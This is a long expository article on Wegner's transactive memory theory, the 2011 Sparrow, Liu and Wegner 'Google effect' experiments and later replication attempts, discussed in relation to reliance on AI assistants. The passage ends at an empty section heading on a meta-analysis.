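# The Google effect and transactive memory as a test of whether relying on AI assistants erodes recall

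## Transactive memory, offloading and the kinds of memory loss

Transactive memory is a shared way of remembering in which each member of a couple or team remembers some things and knows who remembers the rest. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea in 1985 to explain how close couples remember more together than either partner could alone. In 2011 Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu applied it to computers. They reported what psychologists call the Google effect, which is poorer memory for information that a person expects to look up later and, by the original account, better memory for where to find it. People now often cite the Google effect as evidence that AI assistants such as ChatGPT weaken memory.

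If people who use AI assistants every day recall less once the assistant is gone, there could be more than one explanation. Suppose a nurse looks up drug doses on her phone all through a shift, and one night the battery dies and she cannot recall the dose of a common antibiotic. Her memory may have got worse, or she may never have learned that dose because she had no reason to, and would learn it in a minute if she needed it. Wegner's theory treats the second possibility as the normal working of a shared memory, so it helps to know what the theory claims before interpreting a failed recall test.

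### How couples and teams divide what they remember

One partner in a couple may not know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the other. As Wegner put it in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, "You just have to remember who knows it."

The theory borrowed its mechanism from computing. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, pointed out that computers with physically separate memories can share them if each machine has a short directory of what the others contain. People do something similar when they know in outline what a partner knows in detail. Strangers first base this directory on stereotypes about age and sex. It improves as people agree on duties (whoever pays the bills becomes the source on money), find out what the other is good at, and notice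 who had access to what (the partner who took the phone call about Saturday's party is the one to ask about it).

Wegner later named three processes that keep such a system going. *Cognition and the Web*, by Heersmink and Sutton, describes them as part of a critique. On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse might learn that the pharmacist knows about drug interactions (directory updating). When a warning about a new interaction reaches her, she passes it to the pharmacist instead of trying to memorise it (information allocation). When a doctor asks about an interaction, she knows whom to ring, and whom to try next if nobody answers (retrieval coordination).

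Transactive memory spares people duplicate effort, but it typically fails when each person leaves a fact to the other and nobody remembers it. Because members divide up topics, a member tested alone on someone else's topic should do badly.

### The experiment with dating couples

The 1991 paper tested the theory on 59 heterosexual couples who had been dating for at least three months. The experimenters randomly paired each person with either their own partner or a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences, with four on each card and thirty seconds per card, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each sentence. The sentences covered seven categories: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. One alcohol item was "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur". In half of the pairs, the experimenters made each person the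 "expert" in certain categories, using a split copied from an earlier participant's answers. They didn't assign categories to the other pairs.

Partners could not talk while studying, and they all expected a joint test. They then spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle before the experimenters separated them and had each write down every item they could remember. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one member produced. The scores therefore measure unaided recall, meaning what a person can produce from memory without help, in people who had been counting on help.

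| Pair | Categories assigned | Items per pair | Items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating couple | No | 31.40 | 18.90 |
| Strangers | No | 27.64 | 16.31 |
| Dating couple | Yes | 23.75 | 13.66 |
| Strangers | Yes | 30.14 | 18.21 |

Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when no division of labour was imposed, but much less when one was. Wegner and colleagues took this as a sign that the couples already had their own division, which the imposed one disrupted. Consistent with this, partners agreed on which of them was the more expert in an average of 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. Puzzle scores did not differ between the groups, so the instruction had not simply flustered the couples.

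Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores; they usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The published statistics imply about fifteen pairs to a group and a spread of about six items. That puts the couples' natural advantage at a d of roughly 0.6 and their deficit under assignment at roughly 1.1. The deficit is the sturdier result. The advantage passed a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would have missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed one. The authors themselves called it not particularly robust. (The paper also prints a second, conflicting pair of averages for the strangers, 25.43 and 30.78. The test statistic beside them fits the figures in the table better.)

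Couples outscored pairs of strangers because each person remembered more. Adding the two partners' scores and subtracting the pair's score gives an overlap of about 6.4 items for couples and 5.0 for strangers. If partners had split the list, each skipping what the other would cover, couples should have overlapped less than strangers. So in the classic experiment on transactive memory, having a trusted partner did not reduce individual recall and, if anything, improved it. This does not fit well with the simple claim that people remember less when they can store facts elsewhere.

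The only sign of people dropping items came from pairs with assigned categories. Members of couples recalled only 17 percent of the items that were both within their usual expertise and assigned to them by the experimenters, compared with 28 percent for strangers. Nobody had predicted this result, which rests on 21 pairs, and the authors treated it as preliminary.

Research on work teams has mostly measured something other than recall. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a team's transactive memory system as a shared division of labour in encoding, storing, retrieving and communicating information. Encoding means forming a memory when a person first meets the information. Testing all of that directly is laborious, and many researchers use questionnaires. Kyle Lewis's 2003 questionnaire covers specialization (members know different things), credibility (they trust one another's knowledge) and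 coordination (they work together smoothly), according to *transactive memory systems* (2026), a guide from the software company Alfred. Moreland (2009) used a survey of this general kind in *Transactive Memory in the Classroom* and found that, among 209 students in 63 project groups, groups with stronger transactive memory systems performed better. But a team can score high on specialization, credibility and coordination while any one member, questioned alone, remembers very little. Even for couples, measuring whether a group's memory amounts to more than its members' memories added together is one of the field's core difficulties, according to a 2018 review, *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*.

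### Whether a computer can be a partner

An obvious objection to applying transactive memory to machines is that a computer is a tool. Wegner wrote in 1986 that transactive memory can form because people in a group "accept responsibility for knowledge", which a search engine does not do. Heersmink and Sutton argue that most use of the Web lacks the continuous updating, allocating and coordinating that go on between people. A pharmacist learns over months what a nurse knows and tells her things accordingly, but a page of search results involves no such exchange. Heersmink and Sutton prefer to call the Web a scaffold for memory, though they allow that some highly personalised applications on wearable devices may already be capable of deeper integration. Research on teams gives the objection some support. In *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021)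 reviewed 64 studies and concluded that these systems form through communication about expertise, which seems to be missing when someone types a query.

Wegner and Adrian Ward had argued the opposite in 2013, in Scientific American's *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*. People hand facts over to the internet as readily as to a friend or a lover, they wrote, and think of it first when a question stumps them. Like a friend, the internet stores information, provides it on request and even responds to a voice. But it is always available, faster and far better informed than any human partner, and Wegner and Ward thought these differences made its effect on memory stronger. A friend has to be found and may hesitate before answering, while a search result can arrive before a person has remembered anything. They suspected that this speed makes it harder for people to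 distinguish what they know from what they can find.

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different things. Heersmink and Sutton are describing a relationship, and it does look one-sided. Wegner and Ward are describing the user's half of it, which is the directory in the user's head and the decision not to memorise. That half may be all that matters for a question about recall, since the nurse's memory for a dose depends on what she expects from her phone, regardless of what the phone does in return. Still, Wegner and Ward's "as readily" is a stronger claim than their evidence allows, because none of the experiments they describe compared a computer with a friend.

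Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a note, file, reminder or AI assistant, to reduce the mental work of a task. The idea covers the same behaviour as transactive memory without assuming that the aid is a partner. Sidiropoulou and Metallidou (2023), in *Metacognitive phenomena during human–Internet interactions*, take their account of offloading from the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, whose examples range from counting on one's fingers to putting an appointment in a phone. On this account, people choose between their own memory and an external store (any place outside the head where they keep information for later use) according to how reliable and how easy each one seems. Someone who finds that an aid works may come to trust it more and use it more, and so get less practice at doing without it.

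### When the aid composes the answer

Sidiropoulou and Metallidou borrow Ward's distinction between the internet as a storage device and the internet as a source, which becomes important with AI assistants. A nurse who types a dose into her phone's notes has read it, understood it and written it out, so she has had at least one chance to learn it. If she instead asks an assistant how much of a drug to give a child of 14 kilograms, she gets a number she never knew, and she practises neither recalling the dosing rule nor doing the arithmetic.

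In *Doom Researching*, a conceptual paper with no data, Adhikari (2026) expects reliance on AI assistants to make people misjudge what they know. Adhikari argues that people normally come to understand a subject by summarising and comparing, and that an assistant does this work for them and returns fluent prose that resembles their own reasoning. A reader could easily mistake the clarity of the prose for their own. The evidence is mixed. Adhikari cites research suggesting that people can perform better with an AI's help and still overestimate how well they did. But *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments in which looking things up through a digital agent did not raise people's opinion of their own minds, as using a search engine tends to do. An agent with human-like features may even have lowered it. An aid that talks may remind people that the answer is not their own. Neither work settles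 what users later remember, because people's opinion of their memory is a poor guide to what it contains.

Conversation also weakens the objection that a person and a machine exchange nothing, because a nurse can tell an assistant what she already knows and ask for the rest. It is unclear whether this could ever develop into the mutual arrangement that Wegner described. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, notes that transactive memory systems clearly benefit human teams, but says it is not evident that teams of people and AI could develop one.

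### Four explanations of a low score

How badly the nurse with the dead phone does depends first on how someone asks her. In free recall, she has to produce the dose with no cues. In recognition, she judges whether she has seen a given dose before, or picks it out from several. Recognition is usually easier, and people often recognise what they cannot recall. If she cannot recall the dose but reliably picks it out of a list of believable alternatives, she has some memory of it that she is failing to retrieve. If she does no better than guessing on both tests, it is harder to argue that she retains much.

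If she fails both, she may never have encoded the dose. She read it off the screen, drew up the syringe and moved on to the next bed, and ten minutes later she could not recall it. An assistant can contribute to this by letting her attend to the number only for as long as it takes to use it. If she would have formed a stronger memory by working from a printed handbook, then she has learned less because of the assistant. That matters, but it affects only her knowledge of that dose, and she could make up for it by studying.

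The nurse may instead have encoded the dose and then forgotten it in the ordinary way. She might have learned it in a training session, passed a quiz that afternoon and then not needed it for two months, by which time most people would have forgotten it. A colleague who attended the same session and owns no smartphone might have forgotten it too, in which case the assistant did not cause the loss. A single test two months later cannot distinguish this nurse from one who never encoded the dose.

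A more experienced nurse could lose knowledge she once had. For ten years she knew the common doses by heart because she got practice recalling them several times a day. Then the hospital issued phones, she stopped recalling the doses, and after a couple of years she had forgotten them from disuse. The phone plausibly did cause this loss, but what she lost was a body of facts. People usually relearn old material faster than they first learned it (Hermann Ebbinghaus measured the saving on himself in the 1880s), so an afternoon with the handbook might bring most of it back. To show that she had lost this knowledge, someone would need a record of what she knew before the phones arrived.

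The remaining explanation, and the one that alarms people, is that the nurse's ability to remember has declined, meaning that she can remember less unaided even when warned, motivated and given fair time to study. Quizzing her on doses she always looks up can't reveal such a decline, because she has never had a reason to remember them. A better test would give her an hour to learn a set of drugs new to her, with a clear warning that she won't have her phone when she is tested. A worse result than she would have managed before she began relying on a phone would indicate a decline. A nurse could fail every surprise question about familiar doses and still do well on this test, or answer those questions correctly and do badly on it.

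All four can be true of the same person at once, so telling them apart takes a purpose-built design and more than one test. Timing is a further problem. Wegner and colleagues noticed that when a couple breaks up, the person left behind loses everything the partner knew and, for a while, also handles new information in the partner's old areas badly, presumably out of a habit of leaving such things to someone else. A nurse who loses her phone on Monday and takes a memory test on Tuesday may be in much the same position, still reading each new dose as though she could look it up again.

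## The 2011 experiments on saved and erased facts

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* in 2011, three of which tested memory. In those three, students typed facts into a computer, in many cases expecting to see them again, and then had to remember them without the computer's help. The other experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers.

According to John Bohannon's news story in Science (2011), Sparrow got the idea while watching the film *Gaslight*, when she recognised the actress playing the maid but couldn't think of her name. She found the name, Angela Lansbury, on her smartphone and spent the evening wondering how people remembered such things before the internet. Sparrow had presumably known the name once and failed to retrieve it. Her memory experiments instead tested how well people remember statements they read and typed a few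 minutes earlier.

### Whether hard questions bring Google to mind

In the first experiment, Harvard undergraduates answered 16 easy yes-or-no questions in one block and 16 hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, in another. They got 98 percent of the easy questions right and 47 percent of the hard ones, which is close to chance. These details come from *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* (Hesselmann, 2020), which reports an attempt to repeat the experiment.

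After each block the students did a version of the Stroop task. Words appeared in red or blue, and the students pressed a key to indicate the colour while keeping a six-digit number in mind. People read words automatically, and a word already on their mind tends to slow their response to the colour. Eight of the words concerned computers (Google, modem, browser) and sixteen did not (Nike, piano, hammer).

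After hard questions, the students took an average of 712 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 591 to other words. After easy questions, the averages were 603 and 559. The extra delay for computer words was 44 milliseconds after easy questions and 121 after hard ones. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think about searching for it.

Computer words slowed the students even after easy questions, possibly because rare words take longer to read. Hesselmann found neither "Google" nor "Altavista" in the word list that Sparrow and colleagues cited for matching the two sets of words. Rarity could explain a constant delay but not a longer one after hard questions. That longer delay is the important result but also the least secure, because Hesselmann found errors in the statistics behind it and later attempts to reproduce it failed. The number of students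 is also uncertain, since the paper's supplement gives 46 but the published test results fit 69 better.

Even if the effect is real, it shows only that students who think of Google when a question stumps them know where to look, which is the directory half of Wegner's theory. This experiment did not test how good their memories were.

### Recall when the computer seemed to save or erase

The second experiment produced the result people usually call the Google effect. It involved 60 Harvard undergraduates, 37 women and 23 men, according to *Sparrow (2011)*, a page of teaching notes on the study. The paper's test statistics imply the same number, as does the news story in Science, which gives a total of 106 Harvard students for the first two experiments.

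The students read 40 trivia statements one at a time and typed each into a computer. Some statements were probably new to them, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", but they may well have known others, such as the break-up of the space shuttle Columbia over Texas in 2003. Half of the students pressed the space bar to save each entry and expected to have access to their entries at the end. The other half pressed it to erase each entry. The experimenters also told half of each group to try to remember the statements and gave the rest no such instruction.

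Everyone then got a blank sheet of paper and ten minutes to write down as many statements as they could. In the recognition test that followed, the students saw 40 statements, half of them with a changed name or date, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. *Googling to Forget* (Friede, 2013), an undergraduate thesis from Claremont McKenna College, gives the recognition scores from the 2011 paper's supplement.

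| What students believed the computer did | Told to remember | Statements recalled | Correct on recognition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased their entries | No | 31% | 81% |
| Erased their entries | Yes | 29% | 87% |
| Saved their entries | No | 22% | 83% |
| Saved their entries | Yes | 19% | 78% |

Students who thought the computer had erased their entries recalled about twelve of the 40 statements, and those who thought it had saved them recalled about eight. That is a sizeable gap for a change in what the space bar seemed to do. Every student was told one or the other, so there is no baseline to show whether expecting access lowered recall or the prospect of losing the facts raised it. Bohannon, writing in Science, leans toward the second explanation and compares the better recall to an emergency backup.

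The instruction to remember made no reliable difference, and students who received it did slightly worse if anything. Sparrow and colleagues inferred that people respond more to whether information will be available than to whether they expect a test. But Friede notes that they also acknowledged some students may have guessed a memory test was coming, which would have been easy to guess while typing forty trivia statements in a psychology laboratory. If most did, the two instructions were nearly equivalent. Students who had just been told they would get their entries back could also reasonably have taken "try to remember" less seriously than students who hadn't.

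Among students with no instruction to remember, those who expected access recalled nine percentage points fewer statements than the others but did two points better at recognising them. Among students told to remember, those who expected access scored lower on both tests. Each group had only around fifteen students, so these recognition differences deserve little weight. It is more informative that all four groups scored well above the 50 percent that guessing would produce. Students who wrote down only a fifth of the statements could still tell, for most statements, whether a name or date had changed, so they evidently retained some trace of many facts they had failed to recall. The test was a little generous, though, because anyone who remembered the Columbia disaster from the news could spot a wrong date without remembering what she had typed.

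Research on directed forgetting, which goes back at least to the early 1970s, offers an explanation that does not involve computers. In these studies, experimenters tell people which of the items they have just seen they must remember and which they may forget. People later recall fewer of the items they were allowed to forget. Sparrow and colleagues compared their result to this work. A message that an entry is saved on a computer may also give people permission to forget it. Friede also objects that nobody controlled or recorded how long students spent on each statement, so those who expected to lose their entries could have spent longer on them. Later experiments directly examined how hard people study when they expect help.

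### Recognising the facts and remembering that they were saved

The third experiment made the comparison within each person instead of between groups. It appears to have tested 28 Columbia University students, since the news story in Science gives a total of 62 for the last two experiments and 34 took part in the fourth. Each student typed 30 statements and saw a message after each one. The computer reported that it had erased ten of the entries, saved another ten, and saved the remaining ten into a named folder. The six folders were named FACTS, DATA, INFO, NAMES, ITEMS and POINTS.

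The students then saw all 30 statements again, some slightly altered, and answered questions about each. They correctly judged whether the wording had changed for 93 percent of the erased statements, 88 percent of those saved with no folder and 85 percent of those saved in a folder. The highest and lowest rates differ by only 8 percentage points.

This result is small, but it has two advantages over the previous one. First, the message appeared only after a student had finished typing, so she could not have read or typed the saved statements with less care. The cause of the difference came afterwards, perhaps because students repeated to themselves the facts that had just vanished. Second, the same students supplied all three scores. A student who recognises nearly every fact she believes was erased, and slightly fewer of those she believes were saved, has nothing wrong with her ability to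 remember. She treated individual facts differently depending on the message that followed each one.

The students also had to say whether the computer had saved or erased each statement, and here the pattern reversed. They were right for 66 percent of the statements saved in a folder, 61 percent of those saved without one and 51 percent of those erased. Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that believing a fact is safely stored helps people remember that it is available.

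A habit of guessing "saved" when unsure could produce the same scores. The question had only two answers, so a student with this habit would do well on saved statements and badly on erased ones without remembering more about either. The habit would have been sensible, because the computer had saved two-thirds of the entries. If the students remembered what had happened to about 15 percent of the statements of every kind, and answered "saved" for 57 percent of their guesses about the rest, they would answer correctly for about 64 percent of the saved statements and 51 percent of the erased ones. Those figures match the published averages once the two kinds of saved statement are combined. But the averages also fit students guessing evenly between the two answers, in which case the paper's interpretation holds.

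A recent study of phone screenshots found the opposite pattern and has the same weakness. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, had students look at 44 pictures of artworks on their own phones and take screenshots of half of them. Ten minutes later, the 69 students in the final analysis picked the original out of three similar pictures for 78 percent of the artworks they had only viewed and 69.5 percent of those they had captured. Asked whether they had captured each one, they were right for 71.3 percent of the viewed pictures but only 53.5 percent of the screenshots, so saving a picture went with worse memory for having saved it. But students who don't remember taking a screenshot will naturally answer that they only looked, which alone would lower the score for screenshots. The students had no warning of a memory test either, and taking a screenshot differs from seeing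 a message about a folder. The study doesn't support the idea that saving improves memory for what one has saved, though it can't settle what happened in 2011.

The students in the third experiment chose the right folder for only 23 percent of the statements saved in folders. Picking one of the six folder names at random would be right about 17 percent of the time.

### Whether people remember where and forget what

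The claim that people remember where to find a fact better than the fact itself rests mainly on the fourth experiment. Thirty-four Columbia students typed 30 statements, and after each one a message named the folder that held it, one of the same six as before. This time the computer erased nothing. The students first had ten minutes to write down as many statements as they could remember. They then answered a question about each statement's location, such as "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?", by typing the folder's name without a list to choose from.

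The students recalled 49 percent of the folders and 23 percent of the statements. Sparrow and colleagues found this surprising because they considered the statements memorable and the folder names bland. Bohannon wrote in Science that students "easily answered correctly" when asked about folders, although they were wrong about half the time.

The comparison favored the folders. Each folder question mentioned the statement's subject, such as an ostrich, which is a strong reminder, while students had to recall the statements without a prompt. There were also only six folder names, each a single word that came up about five times over the session, while each of the 30 sentences came up once. A student who knew the names could guess the right folder about one time in six, but could not guess that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The cognitive science blog cogsci.nl likened this to comparing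 multiple-choice questions with open ones. Allowing for guessing only lowers the 49 percent score for folders to roughly 39 percent. But the experiment didn't test how well students would recall the statements if they were given a reminder. Friede adds that saving five facts to a folder is unlike ordinary web use, where people usually need to find one page again for one fact.

The third experiment shows how much the form of the test matters. Similar students correctly judged the wording of 85 percent of the statements saved in folders and chose the right folder for 23 percent. After correcting for guessing, the figures are about 70 percent and 8 percent. From that experiment alone, one could conclude that people remember a fact but forget where they saved it, but neither experiment tested the two kinds of memory equally.

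*Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023) tried a fairer comparison by giving reminders for both the statements and their locations. Twenty-two middle-school pupils read 30 statements, most of them labelled with one of four folders and the rest with none. They then answered questions about ten of the statements. For the one about lightning, for instance, they entered whatever they could remember of it and named the folder that held it. They recalled 30.9 percent of the statements and 35.4 percent of the locations, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing also favoured locations, because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. The sample was far too small to rule out a modest advantage for locations, but the results showed no sign of the two-to-one advantage in the 2011 figures.

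Nagam's pupils recalled about 46 percent of the statements when the question about the statement came first, and about 16 percent when the question about the folder came first. Nagam suggests that once people have retrieved a location, they feel less need to retrieve the information. That may be true, though each pupil answered only five pairs of questions in each order. The 2011 students always wrote down the statements first, so the order alone would not have put the statements at a disadvantage, but the lack of a reminder probably did.

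Sparrow and colleagues also looked at the two kinds of recall together. On average the statements divided as follows.

| | Recalled the folder | Did not recall the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the statement | 17% | 11% |
| Did not recall the statement | 30% | 38% |

The researchers emphasized that students remembered only the folder for 30 percent of the statements. This share is larger than either figure for recalled statements, and they took it to mean that people are particularly likely to remember where a fact is when they have forgotten the fact itself. Jarrett (2011) reported this as part of the study's striking finding in *Has the Internet become an external hard drive for the brain?*, an article for the British Psychological Society.

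But the students forgot far more statements than they remembered, so they had more chances to know the folder for a forgotten one. Out of 30 statements, an average student recalled about 8.4 and knew the folder for 5.1 of those, or 61 percent (0.17 / (0.17 + 0.11)). She forgot about 20.4 and knew the folder for 9 of those, or 44 percent (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38)). A student was therefore less likely to know the folder for a statement she had forgotten than for one she remembered.

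These two percentages are approximate and do not appear in the paper. They come from rounded group averages that add up to 0.96 instead of 1, and that put recall of statements at 28 percent where the paper elsewhere gives 23. Adding the missing 0.04 to any one of the four cells still leaves folder recall higher for the statements that students remembered. The averages do not show why folder recall was higher for those statements. Students with better memories, or those who took the task more seriously, would tend to know more statements and more folders, and some statements may have been easier to connect with a folder. The published averages show no sign of a trade-off in which people forget a fact and remember its location, but these differences could hide one. Detecting it would require each student's answers to each statement.

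In the one experiment that could compare memory for each statement with memory for where it was saved, people who remembered the fact were more likely to remember its location. Later writers on AI have nonetheless accepted without question that people remember the location instead of the fact. *The Memory Paradox* (2025), which argues that people still need knowledge of their own in an age of AI, summarises the 2011 work as showing that people remember where to find information "rather than the information itself".

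### What the experiments left out

Nobody in these experiments searched the internet. The computers only appeared to store what students had typed, and Sparrow told Science that she wanted people to think they would have access without having it. This let her control what they expected, but it made the task less like everyday searching. A student who types a sentence out has to read all of it, while someone checking a fact on her phone may glance at a single number. People searching also usually have a question they want answered. The students had no reason to care about the fact about the ostrich, and Friede suspected that many made no effort to remember the statements because they found them dull.

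No group used another kind of aid, either. Jarrett pointed out that students might have done the same if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. In the Science news story, the psychologist Roddy Roediger, of Washington University in St. Louis, called the study convincing but thought the habit was much older than the internet. As a student, he had relied on books and encyclopedias when writing papers.

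All the memory tests came in the same session as the typing, so the experiments could not show how fast people forget, which takes at least two tests at different times. Students who believed their entries were saved may have started with weaker memories and then lost them no faster than anyone else. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), the Google effect is "well-documented" and leads to faster forgetting, and AI systems amplify the underlying habit of offloading. The review cites later work for the claim about forgetting.

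The experimenters did not check which facts students already knew. Some of the 31 percent that the best group recalled in the second experiment was probably old knowledge, like the shuttle disaster, that needed only a reminder. Random assignment evens out such knowledge on average, but with about fifteen students in a group, a few who already knew many of the facts could shift the result. This is less of a problem in the third experiment, because each student served as her own comparison.

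Sparrow and colleagues also did not relate the scores to how much the students used computers in daily life, and no one had tested the students' memory before they got into the habit of looking things up online. If years of searching had weakened a student's memory, her scores would have been lower for saved and erased statements alike, so comparing the two kinds of statement would not have revealed the decline.

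## Attempts to repeat the 2011 findings

Researchers have repeated the colour-naming experiment at least three times without finding the original effect. People usually mean this experiment when they say that the Google effect failed to replicate, but it did not test memory. Some attempts have reproduced the finding that people recall fewer facts when they believe a computer has saved the information, and others have not. Hardly anyone has retested the claim that people remember where a fact is stored better than the fact itself.

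These findings are easy to confuse. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, covers the whole 2011 paper but lists a single attempt, which is marked as failed and tested only colour-naming. The education news site The Hechinger Report wrote that researchers could not reproduce the Google effect in "similar memory experiments", and immediately afterwards mentioned a 2018 article by 24 researchers, who had not repeated any of Sparrow's memory experiments.

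### Colour-naming

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 published experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13. Across all 21, the effects averaged about half their original size.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the first study with a statistically significant result from nearly every paper. Earlier projects had repeated the last one, and the team worried that if this became the custom, researchers would put their safest finding last. The first study in the 2011 paper was the colour-naming one, so the team repeated that and did not repeat the memory experiments.

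The students in 2011 had responded more slowly to computer words than to other words after hard questions. Camerer's team tested 104 people and found a small delay of the same kind, with a p-value of 0.26. This means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Under their rules, they then had to test more people. According to Nosek's *Reporting Summary* for the project, the first sample had to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original, and the combined sample a 90 percent chance of detecting one half the size. With 234 people, the p-value rose to 0.45.

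That p-value implies a d of about 0.05, measured against how much the delay varied from person to person. On the same scale, the 2011 statistics imply about 0.39, if 69 students took part. The new test was also lenient, since the rarity of the computer words alone could have produced a delay.

The team had to rebuild the experiment from its published description because Wegner had died in 2013 and the other original authors did not answer requests for materials. Sparrow responded after the results came out, and Hesselmann recounts the objections. People in the new study had seen each word twice in a block, which Sparrow said should not happen. They had also kept one six-digit number in mind for a whole block, whereas the original students got a new number before every word. Sparrow had run the original in 2006, with words such as Altavista and Lycos, early search engines that few people would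 think of a decade later.

Camerer and colleagues got the same negative result when they counted only the first 24 responses, which removes most of the repetition, and when they included responses with the wrong colour. They thought the number task was an implausible explanation for the failure but could not rule it out.

Hesselmann, a psychologist in Berlin, designed a further study to address Sparrow's objections. Participants got a new number before every word and saw each word only once. The computer words were ones that Germans used in 2019, such as WLAN and WhatsApp, and 31 other people had confirmed that these words made them think of the internet. Hesselmann tested 117 people aged up to 73, some of them friends and relatives of the student experimenters. Hesselmann then kept only the 89 who were 44 or younger so that the sample would resemble the original undergraduates, although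 the preregistered plan had no age limit.

After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830. On average, then, they were slower to respond to computer words only after easy questions, the reverse of the 2011 pattern, but the times varied so much that this could easily be chance.

Hesselmann reported a Bayes factor of about 5 in favour of no effect, which means the results were about five times as likely if question difficulty makes no difference as if it does. With all 117 people included, the factor was about 9. A reviewer, whose comments appear in PeerJ's *Review History*, also asked for a comparison with the specific pattern Sparrow had reported, which gave a factor of about 16. A factor of 5 should not settle the question, because someone who started out 80 percent sure that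 the effect was real would still give it a 44 percent chance.

A few unusually slow or fast responses strongly affected the averages. When Hesselmann removed them, the delay for computer words was 19 milliseconds longer after hard questions than after easy ones. Sparrow predicted a difference in this direction, but the result could be due to chance. The published test statistic implies a plausible range of about −10 to 48 milliseconds, while the 2011 difference was 77 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because Sparrow and colleagues did not report removing such responses, but it is strong evidence against an effect of the original size, though a much smaller effect could still exist.

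Hesselmann also found problems in the original study. In the main text, Sparrow and colleagues reported the crucial test for only four words, comparing Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike, and did not explain why they chose them. If they chose the words after seeing the data, they could have picked out a difference that arose by chance. Such differences would have been easy to find, because each student apparently saw each word only once in a block, and a single response time is very noisy. Sparrow and colleagues also reported a stronger effect among the other twenty words, which is hard to reconcile with the averages they published.

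Sparrow's team first confirmed to Camerer's team that 46 students took part in the original experiment, then said after the replication that the number was 69. The same test result from more people implies a smaller effect, so Camerer's team had somewhat less chance of detecting it than they had planned for.

*No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty* (Shaw, 2022) reported another failure to repeat the finding. People probably do turn to the internet when a question stumps them. Of the 78 people in Hesselmann's study who said what they would normally do about a hard question, 57 said they would look up the answer online. But their colour-naming showed no sign of this habit either, so the task seems to be a poor way of detecting it.

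### Saved and erased facts

Failures to repeat the memory result are harder to weigh because people have often reported them only in passing. According to The Hechinger Report, many researchers at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Psychological Science said they had not found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information. The strength of these tests is unclear without their sample sizes and methods.

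Friede described one small failed replication in full. Ten students and ten older adults typed 20 statements, and the computer reported saving half of them and erasing the rest. Everyone knew a memory test was coming and expected to see the saved statements again before it. The students recalled an average of 6.0 saved statements and 5.2 erased ones, and the older adults recalled 3.4 and 3.5. The 2011 gap was about one statement in ten, and groups of ten people are too small to detect that reliably, though the students' averages differed in the opposite direction from the 2011 result. Friede also asked everyone to rate how interesting each statement was, but the ratings barely predicted recall.

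In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, offered a reason why some replications might fail: participants may not believe that a saved file will be there when they need it. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers first gave participants a practice quiz in which they could consult the trivia they had saved. Later the researchers made the save feature crash, so participants had to answer from memory. They recalled less of the trivia they had expected to look up than of the other trivia. Participants who had found saving unreliable in their practice round showed no such difference. In a second experiment, again with reliable saving, the effect held across ten trivia topics.

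This fits the cognitive offloading account that people rely more on aids they trust. It also makes the effect look much less like damage to memory. If a short practice round can create or remove the difference, people are probably choosing which facts to try to remember, and their ability to remember is unchanged. Experiments with word lists, in which people typically use an aid before the experimenter withholds it, have found larger drops in recall.

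According to the Santa Cruz researchers, the 2011 study had no practice run, and the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out that this leaves unexplained why people needed one ten years later. Friede's account of the original procedure does mention a practice session, but in the fourth experiment, where the computer saved everything. Perhaps Harvard students in the 2000s believed the on-screen message, while later participants had learned to be suspicious of psychologists. Or the original result may have been partly luck, since each group had about fifteen students.

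This explanation was offered after several failures, but earlier evidence supports it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments in which students studied a file of words, then either saved or closed it before studying a second file. They remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers warned them that the saved copy might not be there later. The experiments show that saving a file affects memory only when people trust it to stay saved, but they measured memory for the new words, so they do not show whether people forget what they save.

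Psychologists still disagree about how much weight to give the 2011 study. Hesselmann told Nature that Google effects are plausible but that research on them should meet a higher standard. Adrian Ward, who was Wegner's doctoral student, remains convinced, and Nature notes that the results fit the theory of transactive memory. That fit is modest support, since Wegner's own experiment with dating couples had mixed results. The Santa Cruz experiments are better evidence because the effect appeared under one condition and not under another.

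### Memory for where facts are

Nobody appears to have published a direct repetition of the fourth experiment, in which students recalled more folder names than facts. Nagam's small study came closest, but it changed the test to make it fairer and found no clear advantage for folders. A faithful repetition would probably reproduce the 2011 figures, because its test would again be easier for folders than for facts. A larger version of Nagam's study would be more useful.

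The idea that people remember where they found information online has spread regardless. In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) include it in their explanation of how people use memory online, but they do not report a separate estimate for memory of locations.

### What the meta-analysis combined

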